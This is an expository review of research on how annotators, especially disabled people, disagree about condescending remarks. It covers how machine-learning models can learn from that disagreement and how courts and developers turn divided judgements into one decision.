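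Members who don't object to a remark may have absorbed the beliefs that disadvantage their group, as in Glick and colleagues' first explanation of benevolent sexism. If so, members who endorse those beliefs in a questionnaire should flag fewer remarks. They should also change their minds when someone points out the assumption behind a remark, and not change back later. If women instead accept benevolent sexism for protection, their acceptance should fall as they become safer and less dependent on men, even if nobody explains the stereotype to them.

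Smith and colleagues' follow-up study shows that explanations can change people's minds. About a hundred other disabled people read two sets of notes about ableism in a story, one based on the first participants' annotations and the other written by GPT-4o. They agreed at least somewhat with each set about 72 per cent of the time, and one said they had seen no ableism in the story until they read the AI's notes. But people sometimes go along with a confident explanation, and the researchers did not check whether participants still agreed weeks later.

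Members with different values may notice the same assumption and disagree about how much it matters. The Indian participant who liked recognition for staying positive also said that people who make such remarks don't understand disabled people's lives, but didn't hold this against them. Researchers could look for such cases by asking members separately what a remark assumes about the listener and whether it is acceptable. If members agree about the assumption but still disagree about whether the remark is acceptable after discussing it, they probably differ in values.

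If class, age or culture explains disagreement within a targeted group, people in the same subgroup should agree with each other more than with the rest of the group. Chance and colleagues' interviews suggest such differences, but six or nine annotators per slur are too few to test them. Phutane and Vashistha found a difference between countries, but their participants may also have differed in age, education or type of disability. A better comparison would match people in both countries on these characteristics. It would also need enough people to examine differences within each country, since many of the Indian women objected to a question about whether someone's reproductive system worked.

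Researchers may also recruit unusual members of a group. Chance and colleagues recruited only through AI research networks, and Smith and colleagues chose graduates with some diversity training. People with so much in common normally agree more than a random sample would, so a broader sample could be even more divided.

Researchers could test whether the recruitment method affects ratings by showing the same texts to people recruited offline, for example through day centres and shelters. Phutane and Vashistha's study includes a rough version of this test. They recruited Indian participants for the English comments through Prolific, and for the Hindi versions through personal contacts, disability organisations and social media. Ratings of the two sets did not differ significantly, so the recruitment method may have mattered little. But the language also differed, and the effects of language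 and recruitment could have cancelled each other out.

### Calling some members mistaken

Researchers who believe that members of a targeted group have internalised harmful norms may want to discount their answers. Phutane and Vashistha come close to doing so. They scored the language models against Indian participants' ratings, which they treated as correct, but they also wrote that these participants overlooked the infantilising tone of some comments. These positions conflict. The participants rated "It's amazing how positive you are!" as almost harmless, so a model that flags it has made an error if their ratings are correct. But if they overlooked its tone, their ratings are a poor standard for judging condescension.

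Discounting members' answers also weakens the argument from lived experience. All 45 Indian participants had experience of living with a disability, so a researcher who says that some of them missed condescension needs another way to identify it, such as a definition of infantilising language. The definition then determines the label, and a trained outsider could apply it too.

Researchers can also easily discount only the members they disagree with. A researcher who thinks the members who accept a statement have absorbed society's prejudices should also ask whether those who object learned to do so on a diversity course. The source of a reaction doesn't show whether it is right, and a course may have taught people to notice something real.

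Defenders of lived experience can reply that it makes people more reliable, not infallible. Experienced doctors disagree about scans, but they still read them better than people with no medical training. The comparison is limited, because a later operation may show which doctor was right, while there is often no similar check on whether a remark was condescending.

Defenders who follow Wylie can still appeal to experience and explain the disagreement by saying that some members have not achieved a critical standpoint. But someone must decide who has achieved one, and the argument becomes circular if the test is whether a person objects to the remark. A fairer test would be whether the person knows how people have used such remarks in the past and has considered other members' reasons for objecting or not objecting.

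A more modest defence is that each person has authority only over how a remark affects them. If an Indian man enjoys being called positive and an American woman finds it belittling, both are right about their own reactions. This avoids dismissing either of them, but neither can then speak for all disabled people, so their answers don't produce a single in-group label.

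## Whether models can learn from disagreement

If disabled people disagree about whether "It's amazing how positive you are!" is condescending, a developer could train a model to predict how many people object, or which people do, instead of settling on one answer first. Perspectivism partly depends on models being able to learn this, because keeping every judgement does little for a filter's users if no model can learn from the separate judgements.

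Most tests of these methods used hate speech or toxic comments written by people. A few covered emotions, sentiment, intimacy or politeness, and one dataset contains chatbot conversations.

### Training on soft labels

A text classifier usually has two parts. An encoder turns the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an output layer turns those numbers into a probability for each label. During training, a loss function measures how wrong the probabilities are, and the software adjusts both parts to reduce the loss.

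The simplest way to train on disagreement is to replace the majority label with a soft label. For one text, the loss is:

L = −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ

Here qₖ is the share of annotators who chose label k, and pₖ is the probability the model gives that label. Suppose two of five residents find "Let's get you into a nice clean top" condescending. The table shows the loss for three possible predictions.

| Model's probability of "condescending" | Loss with soft label | Loss with majority label |
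|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 1.85 | 0.01 |

With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.40, the share of residents who objected. The loss with the majority label keeps falling as the model becomes more certain that nobody would object.

Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) trained a model on soft labels and ordinary single labels together. Xu and Jurgens describe this as a way to reduce a model's overconfidence about ambiguous texts. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) reports that the method helped even with labelling parts of speech, a task that leaves little room for opinion.

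Soft labels are unreliable when few people judge each text. If 40 per cent of all residents would object to the care worker's sentence, a random panel of three would include no objector about 22 per cent of the time, and the soft label would then record complete agreement that the sentence is fine.

### One output per annotator

Soft labels don't record who objected. To keep that information, Davani and colleagues gave each annotator a separate output layer on top of a shared encoder. The encoder learns from everyone's labels, while each output layer learns one person's way of labelling. The loss is:

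L = −Σᵢ Σⱼ log pⱼ(yᵢⱼ | hᵢ)

yᵢⱼ is the label that annotator j gave text i, hᵢ is the encoder's representation of the text, and pⱼ is the probability that annotator j's output layer gives to that label. The inner sum includes only people who labelled the text, so missing answers don't affect training. For a new text, every output layer predicts an answer, and the developer can keep the predictions separate or take a majority vote.

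Davani and colleagues tested this on the same hate speech dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues used, which was labelled by 18 annotators. The table compares the models' votes with the human majority labels. Recall is the share of hateful posts that a model labelled hateful.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 |
| A separate model for each annotator | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 |
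| Shared encoder, one output per annotator | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 |

The shared encoder with separate outputs had the best F1 and took only about two minutes longer to train than the ordinary model. It improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms over slurs and names of social groups. But among the 1,945 posts on which the two models disagreed, it missed about 430 that the majority considered hateful, compared with about 150 for the ordinary model. A developer trying to catch slights that other filters overlook might not accept more missed posts in exchange for fewer false alarms.

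The new model beat the ordinary one on two of six emotions. When the researchers kept only annotators with more than 1,000 labels, it did better on four of the six. Most of the differences were small. Jiang and colleagues found that unmerged labels lowered performance on sexism and misogyny.

Separate outputs were more useful for finding texts that divide people. The spread of the predicted answers matched real disagreement better than standard measures of a model's confidence. On a scale from 0 to 0.25, the spread averaged 0.049 when the model's vote was right and 0.170 when it was wrong, so a company could send texts with a wide spread to a human moderator. But a simpler model that Davani and colleagues trained to predict only the amount of disagreement did about as well, so a developer who only wants to find divisive texts may not need to model individual annotators.

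### Annotator embeddings

Separate outputs become impractical with thousands of annotators who each label a few texts. The model can instead learn an annotator embedding, a short list of numbers that represents one person, from that person's labels. It combines the embedding with its representation of the text to predict the person's answer. All annotators share the same output layer, so each new annotator adds only a few numbers to the model. Two wheelchair users who object to the same remarks could end up with similar embeddings even if the model has no other information about them.

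The method can't help with an annotator whose labels the model has never seen. Deng and colleagues (2023) found that for new annotators, a model with embeddings did no better than one that used only the text.

*Not Just Who or What* (Hoeken, Alaçam and colleagues, 2025) studied what such models need to learn. Its dataset has about 4,000 sentences containing potentially hateful words, and 48 annotators judged whether each word was hateful in its sentence. The researchers measured how strongly annotators' characteristics were associated with agreeing with the majority, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The association was 0.141 for individual identity, 0.071 for ethnicity, 0.035 for age and 0.020 for gender.

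The comparison slightly favours individual identity, because a characteristic with 48 possible values would show an association of about 0.06 by chance. Hoeken and colleagues found the strongest association, 0.29, for combinations of individual annotators and the aspect of a person that a word describes, such as appearance or profession, but with at least ten aspects, chance could produce an association of about 0.2.

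Still, individual examples show why a model has to combine information about the annotator and the wording. Two women who both often applied the "hateful" label gave opposite answers about "shrink" in a sentence about a psychiatrist. Models given information about the annotators came closer to matching human disagreement but underestimated it.

### When a group average misleads

Researchers often know an annotator's age or gender but have few labels from them, so they want to predict the annotator's answers from demographics. This risks the ecological fallacy, which is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

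Suppose 100 disabled and 100 non-disabled people judge many patronising remarks. Strict annotators object to 90 per cent of the remarks, and lenient ones object to 10 per cent.

| | Disabled | Non-disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Strict annotators | 60 | 40 |
| Lenient annotators | 40 | 60 |
| Average rate of objection | 58% | 42% |

The groups differ by 16 percentage points. But a model that predicted "condescending" for every disabled annotator and "not condescending" for everyone else would be right only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if it ignored disability. A model that had learnt from past answers which annotators were strict would be right 90 per cent of the time. Adding disability status to that model would not improve its predictions, because in this example strictness accounts for the whole difference between the groups.

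Group membership could add more in real data. For example, a disabled annotator may be generally lenient but object to one remark that most non-disabled people consider harmless.

### Whether demographics add anything

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this on toxicity ratings from 5,002 annotators in Kumar and colleagues' dataset. They began with a model that had one output per annotator, then added a layer for each group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34, so that its members shared part of the model. As a control, they shuffled annotators between groups, which kept the model the same size but removed any link with real demographics.

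For women's ratings, F1 was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with them and 62.4 with shuffled groups. The researchers found no significant improvement for any group by gender, age, education or sexual orientation.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, object that the annotators in the earlier study labelled too few comments, about 22 each, to train 5,002 separate outputs. They also object that the study considered one characteristic at a time, although being a man may mean something different for a graduate than for someone who left school early.

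In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems. They trained the 2024 language model Llama 3 8B on ratings from 2,614 annotators in the United States. Before each text, they put the annotator's demographic details (race, age, gender and education), an identification number, both, or neither. The five datasets covered the intimacy and sentiment of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the safety of chatbot conversations.

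When the model predicted how known annotators would rate new texts, their demographics helped a little and their identification numbers helped much more. Adding demographics to the identification numbers made no substantial difference. Demographics gave the model almost no advantage over the text alone when it predicted the ratings of new annotators.

To find out why demographics helped only with known annotators, the researchers compared annotators whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data with those who shared theirs with others. The improvement came almost entirely from the unique combinations. If a dataset includes only one Black woman in her sixties with a doctorate, for example, the model can use that description to identify her and learn how she rates texts, without learning anything about how other Black women do.

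Zhang and Çöltekin reached the opposite conclusion using a method that combines many annotator characteristics. Their model converts an annotator's profile into a list of numbers. During training, it moves two profiles closer together when the annotators give a text the same label, and further apart when the labels differ. The table shows F1 for predicting individual labels with three encoders. The text-only models learnt from majority labels.

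| Encoder | Hate speech, text only | Hate speech, with profile | Toxicity, text only | Toxicity, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

The main results come from Sentence-BERT, where profiles appear to make a very large difference. With the other two encoders, the gain on hate speech is about 0.01, which is less than the variation between training runs. The gain on toxicity is more reliable, at 0.03 to 0.04, but part of it may come from training on individual labels instead of majority labels.

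The models may again have used the profiles to identify individual annotators. Zhang and Çöltekin tested their models on new texts, but at least 2,262 of the 2,316 hate speech annotators had labelled texts in both the training and the test data. Testing on new annotators would show whether the models had learnt anything about groups.

Zhang and Çöltekin also found that annotators with similar learnt profiles had the same level of education about 2.6 times as often as expected by chance. They take this as a sign that education is strongly associated with how people judge hate speech. But the model calculates each profile from characteristics that include education, so people with the same education would tend to have similar profiles anyway.

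### Predicting the targeted group's ratings

Demographics may matter more when a text is about the annotator's own group, as Sachdeva and colleagues found for race. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) designed a system around this idea. One model predicts which group a text might harm. Another predicts an annotator's rating from the text and a description of the annotator. The system then predicts the ratings of annotators who belong to the group that might be harmed.

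The researchers trained the rating model on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data. The annotator descriptions covered demographics and survey answers, such as whether the annotator had been a target of toxic comments and whether they considered such comments a problem. The table shows the average error in predicting one person's rating on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Information given to the model | Average error |
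|---|---|
| Text only | 0.88 |
| Text and identification number | 0.92 |
| Text and demographics | 0.79 |
| Text and survey answers | 0.79 |
| Text, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

The full system predicted the average rating from members of the targeted group 22 per cent better than a model that ignored individual annotators. Survey answers alone improved predictions as much as demographics alone, which is useful because people may rather be asked about their time online than about their sexuality.

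Fewer than 9 per cent of the combined profiles belonged to more than one annotator, so this model could also have learnt to recognise individuals. The poor result for identification numbers seems to count against that explanation, since a number identifies someone at least as well as a profile does. But Fleisig and colleagues suspect that their model made poor use of arbitrary numbers, which the larger model in the 2025 study used well.

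Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, need to know only which group each annotator belongs to. Their model starts with the representation of the text, h, and adjusts it for the annotator's group a and the targeted group t:

z = h + Wₐeₐ + Wₜeₜ

eₐ and eₜ are embeddings of the two groups, and the W terms convert them to the same form as h. One output layer for the annotator's group and another for the targeted group both score z, and the model adds their scores. The loss is like the one for separate annotator outputs, but with groups in place of individuals. An Asian annotator's label for a post about Black people therefore adjusts the shared encoder, the parts for Asian annotators and the parts for Black targets. The model doesn't need a separate output for every pairing, some of which are very rare.

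The researchers tested the model on hate speech about Asian, Black, Latino and white people, using its predictions for annotators from the targeted group. Its F1 score averaged 0.65 across the groups. A version of Fleisig and colleagues' approach scored 0.55, and a model that considered only the target scored 0.49. When software predicted which group a post was about, the scores fell to 0.59, 0.49 and 0.45.

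This supports using demographics more strongly than a gain from general profiles would, because the model relates the annotator's group to the people in the text. But Gupta and colleagues did not include a model that could distinguish individual annotators, so their results don't show whether group information would improve such a model. Training on every group member's answer instead of one merged answer per group raised F1 only from 0.64 to 0.65. The model identified 70 per cent of the hateful posts in the results for Black people but 53 per cent in those for Asian people.

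### Prompting with a demographic profile

Prompting requires no training on labels. A developer tells a language model to answer as, for example, a 70-year-old Latina woman with a college degree, then asks how offensive a comment is. Repeating this with different profiles produces a simulated panel, which would be much cheaper than recruiting people who rarely work on annotation platforms.

Orlikowski and colleagues tested this method in their 2025 study and found that adding a profile to the prompt sometimes improved Llama 3's predictions and sometimes made them worse. Prompting usually did worse than training on human ratings, even when the trained model was given only the text. The exception was offensiveness, where the trained text-only model mostly learnt to predict the most common rating.

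Xu and Jurgens cite similar findings by Hu and Collier (2024), in which profiles explained only a small part of the variation in people's answers. They also warn that the results depend heavily on the prompt's wording and the choice of model, and may reflect stereotypes.

A simulated panel can also hide disagreement within a group. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that chat models given a demographic profile tended to put most of their probability on a single answer. If a developer asks for a disabled person's view of "You shouldn't let your disability hold you back", the model may give nearly the same answer every time, although disabled people disagree a great deal about kind-sounding remarks.

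Newer models that reason before answering don't clearly solve this. Xu and Jurgens describe one 2026 study in which reasoning improved predictions of disagreement, and another in which long reasoning helped the model settle on a final answer more than it helped the model match the spread of human answers.

### How to score a model of disagreement

Suppose four non-disabled annotators and one disabled annotator judge 100 remarks. The disabled annotator objects to 30 of them, and the others object to only 10 of those 30 and to none of the rest. Measured against the majority labels, a model that predicts the disabled annotator's answers perfectly would be 80 per cent accurate, while a model that never flags anything would be 90 per cent accurate.

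Researchers therefore disagree about how to score these models. One alternative is to compare each prediction with the answer given by the annotator it is meant to represent, using F1 or average error. Another is to compare the predicted share of annotators choosing each answer with the actual share. The 2025 Learning with Disagreements shared task, a public competition, scored systems both ways on irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference.

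Cross-entropy, the loss for soft labels above, can also serve as a score for predicted shares, but it is hard to interpret. A perfect prediction scores 0.67 for the care worker's sentence and 0 for a unanimous text, so a model can look worse just because its test set contains more divisive texts. Cross-entropy also penalises errors of the same size differently. If 40 per cent of people object and the model predicts 10 per cent, its score is 0.31 worse than the best possible. If 10 per cent object and it predicts 40 per cent, its score is 0.23 worse. Xu and Jurgens cite Rizzi and colleagues (2024), who criticise the measure partly for this asymmetry.

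For ratings on a scale, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) used Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted ratings would have to move, on average, to match the real ones. If half the annotators rate an email 1 and half rate it 5, a prediction that everyone will choose 3 gets the average right but has a distance of 2. A prediction of half 2s and half 5s has a distance of 0.5. By this measure, identification numbers improved predictions most for texts annotators disagreed on.

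Scores based on the share of annotators who gave each answer don't measure whether a model predicted the right people's answers. A model could correctly predict that two of five residents will object to the care worker's sentence but pick the wrong two. Scoring the predictions for each annotator would reveal this error, but these scores are unreliable for small groups. In Zhang and Çöltekin's hate speech test, 64 of more than 10,000 labels came from non-binary annotators. Xu and Jurgens suggest also checking whether a model's predictions preserve which annotators agree with one another. They complain that most researchers who compare a model's performance across groups report the gaps without explaining what would count as fair.

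### Too few examples of condescension

None of the studies above tested these methods on condescension, paternalism or objectification. The politeness ratings in the 2025 study are the closest to these. But "Well done, you got the change right" is both polite and condescending, so a model that predicts politeness ratings well might still predict condescension ratings poorly.

Rare labels make individual annotators harder to model. In the emotion data, annotators applied the label "fear" to fewer than 2 per cent of texts on average, and for some annotators the model had no positive examples to learn from. About 9 per cent of the paragraphs in *Don't Patronize Me!* are condescending. Someone who labelled 20 of them would see about two condescending ones, too few for a model to learn much about what that person finds condescending.

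Researchers could ask each annotator to label more texts, but on a fixed budget they could then hire fewer people. Suppose a team can pay for 20,000 labels and one annotator in ten is disabled. With 20 annotators, each would see about 90 condescending paragraphs, but only two annotators would be disabled. With 1,000 annotators, 100 would be disabled, but each would see only about two condescending paragraphs.

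## How divided judgements become one decision

A filter has to pass or block a comment even when people disagree about it, so a developer whose model predicted every annotator's rating correctly would still have to choose between the two. Training a chatbot poses the same problem, because it has to favour some replies over others. Perspectivists, who keep every annotator's judgement, therefore also need a rule for turning ratings into one answer.

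Suppose a stranger comments under a wheelchair user's holiday photo, "Good for you, getting out on your own!" Ten annotators rate the comment for condescension from 1 to 5, and a score above 3 counts as condescending. The two wheelchair users among them give it 5 and 4. The other eight give it 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4.

### Four rules, two answers

The table compares four ways of combining these ratings, and shows what each would give if the second wheelchair user had rated the comment 3 or 2 instead of 4. Equal weighting means averaging each group separately, then averaging the two results. For the original ratings, that gives (4.5 + 2.125) / 2, or 3.31.

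| Rule | Wheelchair users give 5 and 4 | 5 and 3 | 5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 of 10: no | 2 of 10: no | 2 of 10: no |
| Plain mean | 2.6: no | 2.5: no | 2.4: no |
| In-group vote | 2 of 2: yes | 1 of 2: tie | 1 of 2: tie |
| Equal weighting | 3.31: yes | 3.06: yes | 2.81: no |

Majority vote is easy to explain, and one eccentric annotator can rarely change the result. But it doesn't reflect how strongly people object. The plain mean does, although it gives more influence to people who use the ends of the scale. Neither rule gives the two wheelchair users much influence here. Even if both had given the comment a 5, the mean would have been 2.7 and the vote would still have been three to seven.

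The case for the in-group vote is that wheelchair users have heard such remarks before and are the ones who have to read them. One objection is that two people are too few to speak for a group whose members often disagree about kind-sounding remarks.

Weighting the two groups equally keeps some influence for the other eight annotators, who may notice that the remark is ordinary politeness. But each wheelchair user's rating then counts four times as much as one of theirs, so a careless click by one wheelchair user could decide the outcome. It is also hard to justify equal weights over, say, two to one.

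### Whose error is worse

If the filter wrongly blocks the comment, it silences someone who meant to be friendly. If it wrongly passes the comment, the wheelchair user has to read a slight. How many objections should be enough depends on how bad each error is. Let s be the share of readers who would find the comment condescending, M the harm to each of them if it stays up, and F the loss to each of the other readers if it disappears. Blocking it does less harm than passing it when:

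sM > (1 − s)F

If three readers in ten would object to a comment, blocking it is better only if missing a slight is more than about 2.3 times as bad as wrongly blocking a comment. A developer who uses majority vote in effect treats the two errors as equally bad. One who blocks anything that a tenth of readers object to treats missing a slight as at least nine times as bad as wrongly blocking a comment.

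The share of readers who would object also depends on who the readers are. Both wheelchair users objected, but only one of the other eight annotators did. If readers react in the same proportions, 30 per cent would object on a site where a fifth of them use wheelchairs, and 56 per cent on a site where half do. Moderators of the two sites could therefore reach opposite decisions about the comment even if they agree on how each group reacts to it and how bad each kind of error is.

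### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that makes developers state whose judgements count. The developer describes who should fill twelve jury seats, for example four Black women, four conservatives and four people over 65. The software finds annotators in a dataset who fit each description. It then predicts how they would rate a new comment, without asking them to rate it, based on the text, their earlier ratings and their groups.

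The software averages the twelve predicted ratings, then repeats the process with other annotators who fit the same descriptions. After 100 juries, it takes the median of their averages, so one unusual juror or one bad prediction has little effect. It can also report how many juries would have reached the same verdict.

Gordon and colleagues trained the system on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings of human-written comments. On a scale from 0 to 4, its predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a model that made the same prediction for every annotator. The improvement was largest for Black annotators, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only annotators' groups had an average error of 0.81, which suggests that much of the improvement came from learning about individuals.

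The researchers then asked 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord and Reddit, to design a jury for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the juries. The dataset's annotators were 74 per cent white, but the moderators gave about three quarters of the seats to people who were not white. On average, the juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6 per cent of comments. Two annotators chosen at random disagreed about these comments 46 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for other comments.

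The 13.6 per cent figure probably overstates the effect of choosing different jurors, because the comparison also involved different models. Gordon and colleagues found that their model was more accurate than the standard one even at predicting the average rating from the people who had actually rated a comment. Some verdicts may therefore have changed because the predictions were better.

Their software can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. In the wheelchair example, suppose jurors from each group give the same average rating as the annotators from that group. With four wheelchair users among the twelve jurors, the score is 2.92 and the comment passes, but with five the score rises to 3.11 and the filter blocks it. Because changing one juror reverses the outcome, a developer should be less confident in either verdict.

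### The charge of political bias

Critics can object that a developer who chooses the jurors also chooses the verdict. In one of the paper's own examples, the imaginary owner of a social network tries out different juries, builds one that she thinks represents her community, and is pleased when the classifier's decisions start to make more sense to her. She then consults her users, but an owner with strong political views could follow the same steps and stop as soon as the jury agreed with her.

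The moderators' reasons for their choices partly support the objection. Seven of the 16 considered whether a group had relevant experience or knowledge, which is a reason to trust its judgement. But three considered whether a group was likely to agree with other groups about what is toxic, which comes close to choosing jurors for their votes. Still, the moderators did not fill their juries with political allies, since the shares of liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly from those in the dataset.

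Gordon and colleagues reply that every classifier already has a jury, made up of whoever happened to label the data. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks majority vote is neutral. But nobody selected those labellers with a verdict in mind, which is one advantage they have over a chosen jury.

Developers can keep some of that advantage by deciding who sits on the jury before they see how it votes. They can also apply the same rule to every group, so that if comments about Muslims go to a jury with extra Muslims, comments about evangelical Christians go to one with extra evangelicals. Gordon and colleagues suggest a version in which half the seats stay fixed and the other half depend on the subject of the comment.

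They also want organisations to publish the composition of their juries and let the people affected challenge it. They compare this to a Batson challenge, a US court procedure for objecting when the other side removes jurors for a prohibited reason, such as race. But publishing only jurors' race and gender wouldn't reveal every bias. In Sap and colleagues' study, annotators' beliefs about racism predicted their ratings of anti-Black posts much better than their race did, so two juries with the same demographics could reach different verdicts.

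### The reasonable woman

Courts have long had to decide whose reaction to a remark counts. In the United States, an employee can sue over sexual harassment that is severe or pervasive enough to create an abusive working environment. In the past, judges usually asked how a "reasonable person" would see the conduct.

Kerry Ellison, an agent at the Internal Revenue Service, complained about a colleague who repeatedly asked her to lunch and wrote her letters. One read: "I have enjoyed you so much over these past few months. Watching you." The letters contained no insult or threat, and the trial court considered the matter trivial. In *Ellison v. Brady* (1991), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit disagreed, holding that the conduct should be judged as a reasonable woman would see it. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the judges thought a supposedly sex-blind standard "tends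 to be male-biased".

*A Reasonable Woman Approach to Hostile Environment Sexual Harassment*, a 1992 law journal article, sets out the court's reasoning. Women are more often victims of rape and sexual assault, so they may see a threat where a man sees only a clumsy advance. But the court also wanted to protect employers from the complaints of a "rare hypersensitive employee", so one woman's distress was not enough. If a man sued, a "reasonable man" standard would apply.

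Judge Stephens dissented, arguing that the law should be neutral between the sexes and that the majority had cited no evidence that men can't see what women see. As evidence, the article cites a survey in which 67 per cent of men but only 17 per cent of women said they would feel flattered if someone at work asked them to have sex. This shows that the two groups react differently, but a man could still know how most women would react.

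Unlike an in-group vote, the reasonable woman standard gives women no extra votes. Male and female jurors all judge how a reasonable woman would see the conduct. In the wheelchair example, all ten annotators would judge how a reasonable wheelchair user would take the comment. This avoids relying on two people, but it requires outsiders to predict other people's reactions, which Democrats and Republicans did poorly in Pandita and colleagues' study of offence.

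Not all other courts followed. When the article appeared, five federal circuits used the reasonable person standard, and the US Supreme Court referred to a "reasonable person" in *Harris v. Forklift Systems* (1993). But the Ninth Circuit has kept its approach, and in its model jury instruction, *Civil Rights—Title VII—Hostile Work Environment—Harassment Because of Protected Characteristics*, it still tells judges to write "reasonable woman" or "reasonable man". In *Diane Hodge v. Denis McDonough* (2023), it described the test more generally, as the perspective of a member of the protected group.

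Under the same instruction, the person who sues must also have found the environment hostile herself. A filter that applied both tests would block the comment only if the woman in the photo minded it and a reasonable wheelchair user would too. If she enjoyed the remark, it would not be blocked just because outsiders took offence on her behalf. But a filter usually has to act before she has seen the comment, and the two wheelchair users on the panel can't say how she would feel.

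Developers can't borrow the legal threshold, however. Another model instruction, the Ninth Circuit's *Hostile Work Environment Defined*, excludes teasing, offhand comments and isolated incidents unless they are extremely serious, so a single "Good for you" would never qualify. Under the instruction, jurors also consider how often the conduct occurred and its cumulative effect, but a filter that judges each comment separately can't. Someone who gets the same remark under every photo may have a stronger complaint than any one comment suggests.

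### Perception, circumstances and reasonableness

British harassment law lists factors to consider instead of describing an imaginary person. According to the *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* (2010), harassment includes unwanted conduct related to a characteristic such as disability if its purpose or effect is to violate someone's dignity or create a degrading or offensive environment for them. Section 26 of the *Equality Act 2010* (2010) requires a court judging the effect to consider the recipient's perception, the other circumstances, and whether it is reasonable for the conduct to have that effect.

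The three factors would help a moderator think about the holiday photo. The woman's own reaction is evidence of her perception. The circumstances include whether the commenter is a stranger or a friend who knows she has just recovered from an operation. Reasonableness depends partly on what such remarks usually imply about disabled people. Annotators who see only the sentence can help judge reasonableness, but can't help much with the other two factors.

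The section doesn't weight the factors, so two judges could consider all three and still disagree. *The Future of Equality*, from the think tank Policy Exchange, objects that the claimant's perception sometimes leaves too little room for an objective assessment. The section requires courts to consider reasonableness, so the objection is more to how courts apply the section than to its wording. But an opposite worry applies to both countries' standards. The 1992 article cites the legal scholar Nancy Ehrenreich, who warned that an appeal to reasonableness can make any result seem fair. A judge who has never thought about condescension may consider it unreasonable to mind it.

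### Asking for reasons

All four rules in the example treat the ratings as fixed. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that this wastes much of the value of disagreement. They call it "perspectival homogenization" when part of an AI system's development excludes or weakens relevant disagreement, as majority vote and averaging can.

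Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend asking annotators for reasons and, where possible, letting them respond to one another. They don't think a better formula for combining ratings or a more diverse panel would be enough. If annotators work alone, those who recognise a slight can't explain it to the others, and a researcher may mistake their ratings for errors.

Suppose a wheelchair user on the panel explains that strangers often praise her for going to the shops, as if they had expected her to stay at home. Three annotators then change their ratings of the comment from 2 to 4. Six of the ten now consider it condescending and the mean rises to 3.2, so all four rules give the same answer. If those three instead keep their ratings, the researcher at least knows that they understood the assumption and still thought the comment acceptable.

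Reasons also help researchers decide how much weight to give a rating. Fazelpour and Fleisher point out that not every minority view should be kept, and that a bad argument is grounds for trusting a judgement less. Like Wylie, they don't think belonging to a marginalised group is enough on its own, so they prefer to work with community leaders and advocacy groups, whose members are more likely to have thought about the problem together.

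This approach still requires someone to judge the arguments, and that person's identity may affect which ones seem convincing. People who write well have an advantage over those who recognise a slight but can't easily explain it. Annotators might also change their ratings only to avoid looking prejudiced, and advocates may not share the views of the people they speak for. Fazelpour and Fleisher accept that discussion can cause friction and works best when people feel free to disagree, which is difficult to arrange among strangers doing paid online tasks.

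Their argument about confidence is easier to act on. If well-informed people disagree about a comment, anyone who relies on the label should be less sure of it. This applies even to questions with a correct answer, such as a medical diagnosis. A developer could therefore report how many annotators agreed with a label, for example "yes, three in ten agreed", whichever rule produced it.

### A different rule for each use

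A platform can apply different rules to different uses of the ratings. Fazelpour and Fleisher approve of methods that leave disagreement unresolved until someone has to make a decision. A developer who has kept the individual ratings can then choose a rule based on the harm a mistake would cause. The table shows one reasonable set of choices for the wheelchair example.

| Use | Cost of acting wrongly | Possible rule | Result |
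|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a post | Silences its author | Most people in both groups object | Leave it up |
| Warning the author | Causes brief annoyance | At least three in ten object | Warn |
| Revising a model's own reply | Makes the reply less warm or useful | Equal weighting | Revise |
| Passing the case to a person | Takes up a moderator's time | The groups' averages differ by two points or more | Pass it on |

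Removal needs the strictest rule because it can silence a comment's author. Requiring a majority in both groups prevents a few sensitive annotators from getting a comment removed, but it also lets outsiders veto a complaint that every wheelchair user on the panel supports. That veto may be acceptable when the comment is a clumsy compliment, but not when it reveals someone's home address.

A warning leaves the decision to the author, so a platform can issue one on weaker evidence. The warning can also describe the disagreement accurately, for example by saying that some wheelchair users find remarks like this condescending. Authors who see too many warnings may stop reading them or feel patronised.

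A developer can change a chatbot's reply without taking anything away from a human author. For example, "How was the trip?" could replace "Good for you, getting out on your own!" and serve just as well. This is a reason to give the people described more influence over a model's replies than over other people's posts. But a change made through training affects thousands of later conversations. A model trained to avoid everything that two annotators disliked might stop praising disabled users altogether, including those who appreciate encouragement, as some of Phutane and Vashistha's Indian participants did.

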